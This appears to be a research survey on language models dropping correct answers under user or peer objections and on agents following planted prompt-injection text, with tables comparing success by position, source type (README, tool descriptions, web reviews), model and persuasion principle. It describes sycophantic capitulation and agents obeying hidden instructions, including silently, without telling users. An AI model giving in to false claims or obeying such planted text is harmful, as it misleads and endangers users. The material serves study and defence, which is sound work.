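When GPT-4.1 faces a full argument, it corrects 49.0% of its wrong answers and drops 23.5% of its right ones. If it starts out right half the time, as in the experiment, its accuracy rises by about 13 points. If it starts out right 90% of the time, its accuracy falls by about 16 points, because it has many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. The break-even starting accuracy is 49.0 ÷ (49.0 + 23.5), or 68%. It rises to 75% when GPT-4.1 judges the answers side by side, which is one reason to consider that setting as a defence.

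The formula assumes that objections are equally likely whether the model is right or wrong. A knowledgeable user mostly objects to mistakes, so giving way to that user is more worthwhile than the formula suggests. The rival hotel owner objects whenever the agent is about to book elsewhere, and his claim is false every time. In his case, all that matters is how often the model adopts his claim when its original answer was right, and the best rate is zero.

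### Before the question or after the answer

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, came closer to changing only the position of the objection. They put a sentence in which the user guesses a particular wrong option either before the question or after the model's answer. Fully or partly trained chat models followed the guess on 12 to 52% of the questions they could otherwise answer when it came before the question, and on 61 to 100% when it came after their answer.

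The user's guess had a much larger effect after the answer than before the question, but moving it also turned it from a hint into a disagreement. Yao and colleagues measured how strongly a model favored its own answer over the suggested one. They defined the gap as the log probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested answer. The push is the amount by which the suggestion shrinks this gap, and the model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the initial gap.

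Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 90% and the suggested one 5%. The ratio is 18 to 1, so the gap (the natural log of the ratio) is 2.9. A push of 2 divides the ratio by about 7.4, which leaves 2.4 to 1, so the model keeps its answer. If the probabilities were 60% and 30%, the gap would be only 0.7, and the same push would change the answer. A model can therefore have a low rate of changed answers because it gives its own answers high probabilities, even if suggestions push it as much as they push other models.

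When the suggestion came before the question, only a few percent of the firmest fifth of answers changed. Firmness gave much less protection when the suggestion came after the question. OLMo-2 changed all of its firmest answers, the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B changed nearly all of theirs, and Qwen2.5 7B changed about a quarter. Mistral's base model, which was trained only to predict text, kept its firmest answers wherever the suggestion came. This suggests that late position alone isn't enough to make a model drop a firm answer, although Llama's base model followed the late suggestion about half the time, however firm its answer was. All of these models had to reply with a single letter and could not reason first.

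### Objections that name an answer

An objection can say that the model is wrong, propose another answer, or do both. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested the two parts separately in conversations with open models about short factual questions. Stating the right answer corrected many errors, whether or not the objection also said the model was wrong, and stating a plausible wrong answer led models to give up many right ones. Saying only that the model was wrong made models change some right answers but rarely corrected a wrong one.

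Qwen2.5-7B gave 81 answers that were still wrong after one repeated request. Asking again, up to the fifth turn, fixed two of them, and starting a new chat fixed none. Giving the model the right answer fixed 75 to 95%, depending on the phrasing. The model could often copy a correct answer that it could not find by itself, but copying also makes it vulnerable to false answers.

Tran then replaced the user's remark with a sentence retrieved by keyword search, which is closer to an agent's situation. Sentences that contained the right answer fixed 67 to 76% of the stubborn errors, while those that lacked it fixed at most 12%. Across four models, sentences without the right answer also made up to 70% of correct answers wrong. A document can therefore change a correct answer without containing any objection to it.

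Part of the effect may be priming, in which a word becomes more likely because it has just appeared. Yao and colleagues tested a sentence that mentioned one of the listed options without recommending it. This sentence had between half and all of the effect of one in which a professor of the subject endorsed that option.

### Current frontier models

Most of these experiments used small or older models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in about 760,000 trials. Each trial replayed a question, the model's answer and one line from the user, then asked the model to answer again. A matching trial left out the user's line, and its result was subtracted to remove changes of answer that would have happened without that line.

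The first set of questions asked whether the narrator of a short story had done something morally wrong. GPT-6 Astra changed its original answer in only 2 of 24,000 trials, and Claude Opus 5 rarely changed its answer either. Other models changed theirs much more often. When the user said they were fairly confident of the opposite verdict, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38.1 percentage points more often than when the user raised no objection. When the user only said the answer seemed wrong, the increase was 4.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the reverse pattern, with an increase of 2.9 points after the confident objection and 15.2 points after the milder one.

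Across ten of the models, the ranking by sensitivity to opposing opinions was almost unrelated to the ranking by sensitivity to bare challenges (average correlation −0.01). A single rate of changed answers would therefore make either GPT-5 mini or Sonnet 4.6 look robust, depending on whether the tester used an opposing opinion or a bare challenge.

The average also hides large differences between questions. Huang and Zhang estimated each model's uncertainty by asking every question 21 times. An opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where the model's answers were noticeably divided than on questions where all 21 agreed. Even on questions where all its answers had agreed, an opposing opinion made Claude Sonnet 5 change its answer 17.5 points more often. An agent choosing between two similar hotels is probably uncertain, so an average over easy questions understates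 the risk.

Moral questions have no answer key, so a second set of questions was about the result of a short arithmetic program. Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51.1 percentage points more often than right ones when the user was fairly confident of the opposite answer. It showed new calculations in 15% of replies without pressure and in 70 to 91% under most of the polite objections, and most of those calculations reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work, and gave up right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Counting changed answers alone would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's giving in to the user.

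Earlier calculations in the context could also protect an answer. When Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's answer with a full, correct derivation, pressure raised the rate at which the model dropped the right answer by only 4 to 6 percentage points, compared with 17 to 32 when the context held only the result and verdict. A derivation with an error also gave wrong answers some protection. The benefit was unclear on new programs, so this is weak support for having an agent write out its reasons before it reads further.

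Nine of the eleven models ran with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum, unlike many working agents, and the user's objection contained no evidence. The results show that some recent models can resist mere insistence, but not how they would respond to a detailed but false refund notice.

### How confidence changes the result

A more confident objection can be more or less persuasive, depending on the model and on who makes it. Huang and Zhang had the user state the opposing opinion hesitantly, fairly confidently or with certainty. The effect on Sonnet 5 rose from 18.5 to 25.8 and then 31.2 points. For Haiku 4.5 it fell from 35.6 to 14.4 and then 10.8, and for GPT-5 mini it was largest when the user was fairly confident. Yao and colleagues found that stronger wording was more persuasive when users spoke for themselves, but a professor or stranger who "insisted" on an answer had less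 effect than one who "said" it.

The model's own stated confidence also matters. Saying how sure they are can make people harder to persuade. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested whether this works for language models. Six models answered yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hate speech, then read up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. In one version, they also rated their confidence from 0 to 5. The researchers scored resistance as 100 minus the percentage of questions on which the model went from right to wrong.

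Asking models to rate their confidence lowered average resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. GPT-4o mini's resistance fell by 18.7 points on average. Two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, often became more resistant. The study included no frontier models. Huang and colleagues suggest that the rating may bring out doubts that would otherwise have no effect, or that the extra task may interfere with defending the answer, but they did not test either explanation. Until someone does test them, asking for a confidence score is a poor choice of safeguard.

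### Where in training the tendency arises

Three studies from late 2026 found that much of models' tendency to drop a correct answer after a confident objection appears before preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards replies that people or other models rate highly. Researchers have often blamed this training for the tendency, since raters may like agreement.

Yao and colleagues compared models at several stages of training. When the user only doubted the answer, the base models they could measure mostly kept it, while every later version gave way more often. The increase was already visible after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example conversations. Tülu 3 gave way most often after this stage and less often after preference training.

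Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used longer rebuttals, some with justifications and citations, and measured how often models switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Tülu 3 switched 50.9% of the time after fine-tuning and 45.1% after preference training, consistent with the other result, but OLMo 3's rate rose from 60.5% to 63.8%. The base models also switched often, between 59.0% and 78.4% of the time, which seems to contradict Yao and colleagues. Differences in method could explain this. A base model that ignores a bare expression of doubt may still follow a detailed argument, and here another model graded free-form replies, whereas Yao and colleagues read off a single letter.

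Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 open models through 741 stages of training. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, so that every version defended the same position. In most cases, the tendency to change a verdict under opposition appeared before post-training (fine-tuning and everything after it). In OLMo 3 7B, an opposing opinion raised the probability of a changed verdict by 24 points late in pretraining, and by 59 points 2,000 training steps later, after instruction-style text had entered the data. In Apertus 8B, the effect stayed small until fine-tuning. Post-training then raised the average effect for some models and lowered it for others.

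Post-training had a clearer effect on which questions a model gave way on. Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions for the finished Tülu 3 8B, starting from its behaviour without pressure. Adding results from its own preference-stage checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while adding results from a model with the same base but different post-training removed 19%. Two agents built on the same base model can therefore give way on different questions, and testing one reveals little about the other.

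### Debates between models

In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and may revise their own. The disagreement comes from another model instead of a user, so debates are somewhat closer than user objections to the case where an agent reads text from outside sources.

Models sometimes change their answers without being persuaded. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) reports that five copies of GPT-4o changed 37% of their answers to disputed questions when they reconsidered alone. Of the answers that stayed the same in this control, 29.3% changed to another copy's answer once the models saw what the others had chosen. In the main test, corrections outnumbered harmful changes when the available answers included a correct one.

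In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) used a similar control and examined when models change their answers. They interrupted models that were about to revise an answer, after the models had read the others' messages but before they wrote any reasoning. In 65.4% of these cases, Qwen3.5-9B already gave its final answer, compared with 22.3% when it reconsidered alone. The reasoning it wrote afterwards often justified a choice it had already made while reading. The two other models showed the same pattern, one of them less strongly. Statements about a speaker's track record also influenced the models more than the speaker's professional title did.

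Debate can produce agreement without better answers. It raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points in Batra and colleagues' three models. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), one round of debate raised the share of cases in which seven model judges all agreed from 39.5% to 95.2%. In an extreme case from *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Ministral abandoned 70.0% of its right answers to a set of hard arithmetic problems after reading other copies' work. Promising a reward for correct answers did not significantly reduce such losses in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025).

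*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) describes tests in which one agent read the others' arguments and made the decision. Lengthening one adversary's argument for a wrong answer from a sentence to three paragraphs lowered the deciding agent's accuracy on most tasks. For Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy fell by about 3 to 4 points on a test of social bias.

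Other debates changed few answers. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents who began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), recent models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, debated 50 political and social questions. The models voiced much more disagreement on turns where they were instructed to attack the other side's position, but in 92.2 to 96.6% of comparisons they finished with the option they had started with. These questions had no correct answer, so the result shows that the models were stable, but not whether they would keep a right answer.

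Speaking last is often a disadvantage in a live debate. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, put one strong model in a team with two weaker ones and had them speak in turn for four rounds. When the strong model spoke after the weaker ones, it had less influence and the team was less accurate than when it spoke first. The first speaker can influence everything the others write. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports a related effect in debates about moral dilemmas. Claude and GPT agreed within one round nearly 90% of the time when Claude spoke first, compared with 40% when GPT did.

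The order of finished messages can have the opposite effect. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who rearranged viewpoints that agents had written independently and found that the later ones had more influence. Earlier studies of models as outside judges also found that the last speaker had an advantage. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 favoured the side that closed the debate. In *Debatrix* (2024), GPT-4 judged debates between four teams and always chose one of the two that spoke in the second half, usually the last. *Debatrix* suggests this may be because the last speaker can rebut everyone else without being rebutted. A false notice on the last page an agent reads would have the same advantage, unless the agent goes back to check the booking terms.

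## Does the position of planted text change how often agents follow it?

Position often affects how often agents follow planted text, but not in a consistent direction. Some models follow an instruction most often when it is at the end of a document, others when it is at the beginning or in the middle, and several recent models rarely follow it in any position. An instruction that comes late in the task can succeed less often because the agent finishes before reaching it. The kind of source tends to matter more than the instruction's position within it.

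Researchers study this by putting the same planted text in different places and counting how often the agent follows it. The wording has to stay the same because attacks written separately for each place would differ in content as well as location, as *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) points out. Nearly all the planted texts were commands, so the results apply less directly to a counterclaim such as the false refund notice.

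### Start, middle or end of a document

In early tests, planted text had the most effect at the end of the input. In *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection* (2023), researchers gave models a passage and a question about it, and planted a second question in the passage. The planted question harmed the models' performance most when it came at the end. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similar result for models that reason before they answer. Distracting text lowered their accuracy by 48.7% on average at the start of the prompt, 52.5% in the middle and 60.4% at the end. Neither test involved an agent, and in the second the text was in the user's own prompt, which a model has more reason to act on than a web page.

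Guo and colleagues ran a much larger test with agents. Each of their 30 tasks required an agent to consult several sources while writing code, handling an office workflow or using everyday tools such as email and banking. They inserted 24 attacker goals into the same template and placed the resulting texts at the start, middle or end of 36 sources, including wiki pages, hotel reviews and README files, which introduce a software project. They reported the conditional attack success rate, counting a text as read only if it appeared word for word in what the agent retrieved.

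| Type of task | Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Office workflows | GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |

In every row, agents followed planted text most often when it was at the end of the source. Guo and colleagues consider this consistent with a recency effect, since text at the end is closer to the agent's next action. But in coding, the rate was only 0.4 percentage points higher at the end than at the start, which could easily be chance. In office workflows, the rate more than doubled from start to end but stayed low.

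The only large difference in percentage points comes from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. GPT-5.4 followed the same text in 0.3% of tool-use runs, too few to show any effect of position, so it is unclear whether late text works better in tool use generally or only on GPT-4o.

*LongPIBench* (2026), which tests planted instructions in long documents, found a bigger difference. When the researchers moved an instruction from the start of the material to the end, its success rate in code review rose from 53% to 87%. This fits the finding that models recall late text better when the input is long. The models may often have lost track of the early instruction rather than given it less weight.

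The advantage can also reverse, depending on the model. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) had models grade 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers, some of which contained a hidden instruction to award full marks. They tested short and long versions of the instruction, placed at the beginning, middle or end of the paper. Each model graded each paper ten times under each condition, for about 40,000 trials in total.

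GPT-4o mini raised its scores by nearly 20 percentage points on average, with the largest increase when the long version of the instruction was at the end. On the research papers, Gemini 3 Pro raised its scores by more than 10 points when the long version was at the beginning or in the middle, but the long version had no effect at the end. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 barely changed their scores wherever the instruction was placed. Wanjura and colleagues would have found a recency effect if they had tested only GPT-4o mini, and something closer to a primacy effect if they had tested only Gemini 3 Pro.

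*Hidden in Memory* (2026) measured how often text planted in a document got into an agent's long-term memory, and found that the end was one of the least effective positions. For Kimi K2.6, the rate on one of two measures was 6% when the text came before the document, 53 to 61% at three points inside it, and 3% after it. GPT-5.5 had a similar but much flatter pattern, with rates between 3% and 8%. This may be because text attached to the outside of a document looks out of place. However, every run used a defence meant to set external content apart, which could itself have produced the pattern.

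The wording of planted text can reverse the effect of its position, even within one model. In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026) asked a coding agent running on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to explain what a software project does. The README file contained an instruction to run a planted script. In sessions where the agent opened the file, it followed a plainly worded instruction 8% of the time when the instruction was at the beginning of the file, 4% in the middle and 2% at the end. Day and colleagues suggest that by the end, the agent has read enough of the file to treat whatever follows as documentation. When they disguised the same instruction as a system message, the rates were 6%, 7% and 20%.

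The agent's file reader returns 200 lines at a time by default, so the decline for the plain instruction could be partly because the agent may not have read to the end of a long README. However, it evidently read the end often enough to follow the disguised instruction when it was placed there.

The rates also varied a lot between similar tests. In another experiment on the same ten projects, apparently with the disguised instruction at the top of the README, the agent ran the script in 25.7% of all sessions. That is about four times the 6% in the position test, even though the 6% covers only sessions in which the agent opened the file. This large gap is unexplained, so differences of a few points between positions are hard to trust, and the rise to 20% is more convincing than the fall from 8% to 2%.

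Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, found no effect of position. They put an insecure instruction in a comment at the top, middle or bottom of a code file and had two small open models complete the code. DeepSeek-Coder produced vulnerable code in 83.3%, 86.7% and 80.0% of cases, and Qwen2.5 in 76.7%, 70.0% and 70.0%.

With only 30 files per position, the test could have missed a moderate effect. Position also had little chance to matter. Each file was a small piece of a web application, so the top and bottom were probably close together. The prompt also told the model to complete the parts that the comments marked, which made the planted instruction part of the assigned task, whereas a hotel agent has no such reason to obey a notice on a web page.

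### The kind of source

The kind of source that contains the text often matters much more than the text's position. When Guo and colleagues averaged over positions, GPT-5.4 followed instructions in a project's README and to-do files 2.6 times as often as the same instructions in its code and data files. The difference was clearest for the two attacker goals that succeeded most often.

| Where the text was | Secretly list all files | Add an insecure database query |
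|---|---|---|
| README file | 86% | 79% |
| To-do file | 61% | 59% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% |

Agents sometimes followed the text more often when it was in a code file than when it was in documentation. GPT-5.4 wrote code that discriminated between scholarship applicants in 10% of runs when the instruction was in a code file, and in none when it was in the README. It rarely complied with most of the other goals, wherever the text was.

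In the tool-use tasks, GPT-4o followed text in web pages and reviews 55 to 64% of the time, depending on the group of attacker goals, and text in emails 19 to 36% of the time. The hotel notice is on a web page among guest comments, the kind of source GPT-4o followed most often.

Guo and colleagues also put the text in the description of one of the agent's tools, which comes near the top of the context, before anything the agent reads. GPT-5.4 then followed it in 67 to 100% of runs for six of the seven coding goals. For these six goals, the rate was higher than when the text was in any file, although all the files come later in the context. Recency does not easily explain this difference. Models presumably treat tool descriptions as the developer's own instructions. The result shows that a text's apparent authority can outweigh its position, though an attacker who can only write on web pages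 cannot put text in a tool description.

The part of a web page that contains the text can also matter. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) includes a test site with user profiles, where nearly all the successful attacks on Llama 4 Maverick came through the profiles' About section. The paper also compares tasks that sent the agent to a particular part of the site with tasks that only stated the goal. Naming the location generally lowered the success rate of attacks there, but it raised the rate from 52% to 59% for the About section.

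Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *CARI* that coding agents followed the same text far more often when their own actions returned it than when it was in a static file.

Guo and colleagues call this pattern the trust region effect, because agents behave as if they trust some parts of their surroundings more than others. They inferred this trust from behaviour and did not measure it inside the model. The material around the planted text also differs between sources, which could partly explain the pattern. The researchers checked one such difference, file length, in 15 files. Agents followed text in longer files slightly less often, but the correlation was weak and could be due to chance (−0.34, p = 0.22).

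The ranking of sources also depends on the model. GPT-4o was most susceptible to text in web pages, local files and reviews, and Gemini 3.1 Pro to text in shared documents and calendar entries. In the coding tasks, Gemini opened the README and to-do files in less than 5% of its runs, compared with 77 to 88% for code and data files. When it did open the README or to-do files, it often followed the planted text, but this estimate comes from few runs. Looking only at how often an agent follows text it has opened could mislead a developer, because a source that the agent almost never opens is a small risk in practice.

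### Early or late in the task

The steepest reported effect of position comes from *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), which varied how far into a task the agent met the planted text. Rashidi gave GPT-4o mini 20 short office tasks, such as listing the week's meetings or summarising a financial report, each with a planned sequence of three tool calls. Rashidi planted an instruction in the output of one call, from the first to the fifth, and ran every task once at each position. The attack succeeded in 60% of runs at the first call, 20% at the second, 10% at the third, and none at the fourth or fifth.

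These rates count all runs, including those in which the agent finished before it reached the planted text. Rashidi also reported how many agents made enough tool calls to reach it, so readers can calculate the rate among those agents.

| Call whose output held the text | Runs | Agent reached the text | Agent followed it | Success rate, all runs | Success rate, runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
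| First | 20 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| Second | 20 | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| Third | 20 | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| Fourth | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Many agents answered the user after a single call. In the task about the week's meetings, for example, GPT-4o mini found all it needed in the calendar, so it never opened the contact list that held the planted text. No task required a fourth call, so agents reached one only when they made extra calls.

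The overall success rate is a product of two shares:

success rate = share of runs that reach the text × share of those runs that follow it

This makes it possible to estimate how much of the fall comes from agents finishing early. The success rate fell by 40 percentage points between the first and second calls. If agents at the second call had followed the text as often as those at the first, the rate would still have dropped to 23% (35% × 67%). Early finishing therefore accounts for about 37 of the 40 points. By the same calculation, it accounts for about 37 of the 50 points lost by the third call and 47 of the 60 lost by the fourth.

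Agents that reached the text may also have been less likely to follow it when it came later, but there were too few runs to be sure. The difference between 12 of 18 at the first call and 2 of 7 at the third could well be chance (p = 0.18 in Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). Across the third, fourth and fifth calls combined, agents followed the text in 2 of 12 runs, which makes chance a less likely explanation (p = 0.01). But that grouping was chosen after seeing the results, and it includes the same tasks more than once.

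The agents that got further were also working on different tasks. In the four tasks about files, the agent usually had to find a file with one call and open it with the next. The attack succeeded twice at the first call and three times at the second, so the later position was no disadvantage in these tasks. Rashidi suggests that by the third call, an agent has read so much harmless material that a planted instruction seems irrelevant, but also mentions the difference in tasks as a possible explanation. Adding neutral tool outputs before the planted text while keeping the task the same could separate these two explanations.

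There are further reasons to be cautious about the study. Rashidi used the number of tool calls an agent had made to judge whether it had reached the text, without checking what it had read. A software bug also kept the text from reaching the agent in five combinations of task and position, though Rashidi reports correcting the data.

The paper gives conflicting success rates for attacks at the first call when the agent's turns were limited. In a summary chart, it gives rates of 10%, 65% and 65% for limits of three, five and seven turns, and describes the lowest limit as blocking attacks. In the detailed results, the rates are 60%, 60% and 65%, and Rashidi concludes from these that the limit makes no difference.

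GPT-4o mini is also an old model. Rashidi ran the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, which never followed the planted text. When the text was at the first call, Haiku answered without using any tools in 9 of 20 runs, so only the other 11 runs tested its resistance.

Rashidi recommends filtering at least the first tool output because 12 of the 18 successful attacks happened at the first call. That share depends heavily on how short the tasks were. If agents had needed all three calls, more of them would have reached the later text, and it would probably have accounted for more of the successes.

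Day and colleagues found a similar pattern when they planted the disguised instruction in source files at different folder levels of code repositories. The attack succeeded in 38% of all sessions at the second level, 24% at the third and 8.5% at the fourth. Among sessions in which the agent opened the file, it succeeded about 40% of the time at each of the first three levels and less often only at the fourth. The success rate therefore fell between the second and third levels mainly because the agent opened the deeper files less often.

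Guo and colleagues tested the effect of reading order, counting only runs in which the agent read the planted text. They wrote a version of one four-source workflow task for each of the 24 possible reading orders. Combining these versions with four places for the text, five attacker goals and three positions within a source gave 1,440 runs of GPT-5.4.

| When the agent read the source with the planted text | Conditional attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
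|---|---|---|
| First | 6.8% | 4.4–10.4% |
| Second | 3.5% | 1.9–6.2% |
| Third | 5.4% | 3.4–8.7% |
| Last | 4.9% | 3.0–7.9% |

The rate at which agents followed the planted text did not rise from the first source to the last, although it should have if agents simply gave more weight to whatever they had read most recently. There is therefore no evidence here that an attacker gains by being last. Reading order could still have some effect, because the intervals are wide and the test covers one task and one model.

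This result is compatible with a small advantage for text at the end of a source. An agent can act on a planted instruction right after reading the source that contains it, when that source is the newest thing in the context regardless of reading order. Only the instruction's position within the source changes how much text separates it from that first decision, so an effect of recency on the agent's next action would appear when comparing positions within a source but not when comparing reading orders.

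In the same 1,440 runs, the rate was 6.9% for text in Slack messages, 5.8% for GitHub comments, 4.1% for Confluence pages and 1.4% for Jira tickets. Most of these intervals also overlap, so this experiment gives modest evidence that the kind of source matters more than the reading order. The large differences between files in the coding tasks are stronger evidence.

Agents may be less likely to follow a planted instruction in longer tasks, even if they read it. Guo and colleagues compared coding tasks of different lengths, again counting only runs in which the agent had read the text. The attack succeeded in 23.8% of runs when the task had one job, 12.2% with two or three jobs and 10.7% with four or five. This fits Rashidi's idea that other material competes with the planted text. But the longer tasks also had more user instructions, and the jobs differed, so the amount of material is only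 one possible cause.

Mou and colleagues found the advantage of early text in much longer tasks, where agents were less likely than Rashidi's to finish before reaching later text. Their program recorded which stored items an agent read when there was no attack, then put the instruction in the earliest suitable item, the second earliest or a random one.

When the instruction appeared in an early item, the agent had more steps left to act on it and may also have reread it later. Mou and colleagues calculated success from the share of automatic checks that the attack passed, so partly completed attacks also counted towards the rate.

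They also found that text succeeded more often in later fields of a tool's response, which agrees with the higher rates that Guo and colleagues measured at the end of a source. Planted text can do well both early in the task, because more of the task remains, and late in the tool output, because it is closer to the agent's next decision.

Agents that work from screenshots gave mixed results. In *VPI-Bench* (2025), the planted text appeared either in the agent's first screenshot, for example in the first email of an inbox, or in a later one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more vulnerable to late text and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to early text. Attack success rates were high for both models in both positions, which limited how much difference position could make.

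### Models that rarely follow the text

The choice of model can matter more than any change in position. Guo and colleagues gave the same planted text to eight models and measured how often each one followed it after reading it. They tested GPT-4o only in tool use.

| Model | Coding | Office workflows | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
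| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19.0% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | 43.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |

The three models at the top almost never followed the planted text. Gemini 3.1 Pro had by far the highest rates in coding and office workflows despite its 2026 release, so a newer model isn't necessarily more resistant. Rates also varied greatly by type of task within a single model. GPT-5 mini followed the text in about a fifth of the coding and workflow runs but in none of the tool-use runs.

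A model that almost never follows a planted text can't show whether position matters. Position might not affect GPT-5.6 and the two Claude models, or its effect might appear only with a more effective text. All the rates in the table come from one fixed wording, and a model that resists one wording may follow another. When Mou and colleagues tried six styles of attack on GPT-5, success ranged from 1.2% to 59.1%. Day and colleagues' README test suggests that the best position may also change with the wording. A single test of beginning, middle and end is therefore weak evidence of how a model would respond to a different text in the same places.

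When models don't follow a planted instruction, they usually don't mention it either. Guo and colleagues looked at tool-use runs in which the agent read the planted text but the attack failed. GPT-4o ignored the instruction in 81.3% of these runs, openly refused it in 0.7%, and tried to carry it out but failed in the other 18.0%. GPT-5.4 refused in 33.2% of its runs and ignored the instruction in the other 66.8%.

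Wanjura and colleagues found even fewer warnings among their frontier models, which mentioned the hidden instruction in 1.4% of gradings. Position did affect this rate, which was 4.1% for instructions in the middle of a paper and 0.1% for those at the beginning or end. So when an agent reads a planted notice and disregards it, the user will usually not learn that the notice was there.

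## How often does persuasive text redirect agents in red-team tests and in real use?

In published tests, the share of attempts in which persuasive text redirects an agent ranges from none to almost all, depending on the model, the task and the number of attempts the attacker gets. A model that resists one kind of false claim may accept another. Two of the studies below changed the order of what the agent read. The same text was more effective when it came early in one study, and order made no clear difference in the other. Security researchers have also redirected agents in commercial products, but their demonstrations don't measure how often this happens to ordinary users.

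### One click on a cloned website

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* describes the most direct test of persuasion on agents. The agents worked on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. The researchers wrote 18 ordinary tasks, such as looking up the details of a calendar event, and 35 planted texts. Each of six models ran all 630 combinations of task and text once, for 3,780 runs in total.

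The planted text was in a field that ordinary users can edit, such as the location of a calendar event, and came with a button or link. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked, which took it to a site the attacker controlled. A click is easy to score, and they argue that it is the decisive step because the attacker then controls what the agent reads next. But this success rate doesn't cover what the agent did after the click. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if it achieves the attacker's whole goal, so its success rate is not comparable with this one.

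| Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Runs in which the agent clicked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

Agents clicked in 948 runs, or 25%. Llama could complete only 4 of the 18 tasks even without an attack, so its low rate doesn't show that it resisted the attack. In another 639 runs, agents met the planted text and then used up their 35 steps without finishing the user's task, though the attacker gained nothing either.

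All six models date from 2025. The margins of error, about 3 to 4 percentage points, were also calculated as if each model's 630 runs were independent, although they come from only 18 tasks. The models tended to fail on the same combinations. In the cases where GPT-5 clicked, each of the other models also clicked 74 to 90% of the time.

### Which kinds of persuasion worked

Each planted text used one of the psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of human persuasion. The benchmark's published figures give each principle's share of all successful attacks. Every principle appeared in 540 runs (18 tasks, five texts and six models), so these shares can be converted into success rates.

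| Principle | What it appeals to | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social proof | Others have already done it | 172 | 31.9% |
| Consistency | It fits an earlier commitment | 170 | 31.5% |
| Reciprocity | A favour deserves a return | 134 | 24.8% |
| Scarcity | The chance will soon be gone | 130 | 24.1% |
| Authority | Somebody in charge requires it | 130 | 24.1% |
| Liking | The request comes from somebody pleasant | 113 | 20.9% |
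| Unity | Writer and reader belong to the same group | 99 | 18.3% |

The difference between social proof and unity is too large to be due to chance if the runs were independent. But only five texts represented each principle, so a few unusually good or bad wordings could have changed the ranking. The ranking also varied by model. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b clicked most often after appeals to authority, and Gemini after appeals to reciprocity.

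All 35 texts used some persuasion principle, so the test can compare principles with each other but can't show how much persuasion adds to a plain request to click. Other features of the page mattered more than the principle. In a controlled comparison on one email task, three models clicked a button in 46 to 66% of runs and a link in 6 to 9%.

### Text in the place the agent was sent to read

Another test on the LinkedIn copy placed the planted text in different parts of the site. The user wanted to hire a candidate and asked the agent to check his profile to see whether he was allowed to work in the EU. The rates below are for three open models.

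| Where the text was | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A random post in the main feed | 4% |
| The candidate's own post in the main feed | 9% |
| The recommendation section | 29% |
| The "About" section of his profile | 52% |

Relevance explains the difference better than reading order does. The user had said that candidates state their work permission on their profiles, so the "About" section was the obvious place to look, while the random post had nothing to do with the question. The most successful text was also among the later texts the agent read, because the agent went through the feed to reach the profile. But Guo and colleagues, who did vary reading order separately, found no advantage for the source the agent read last.

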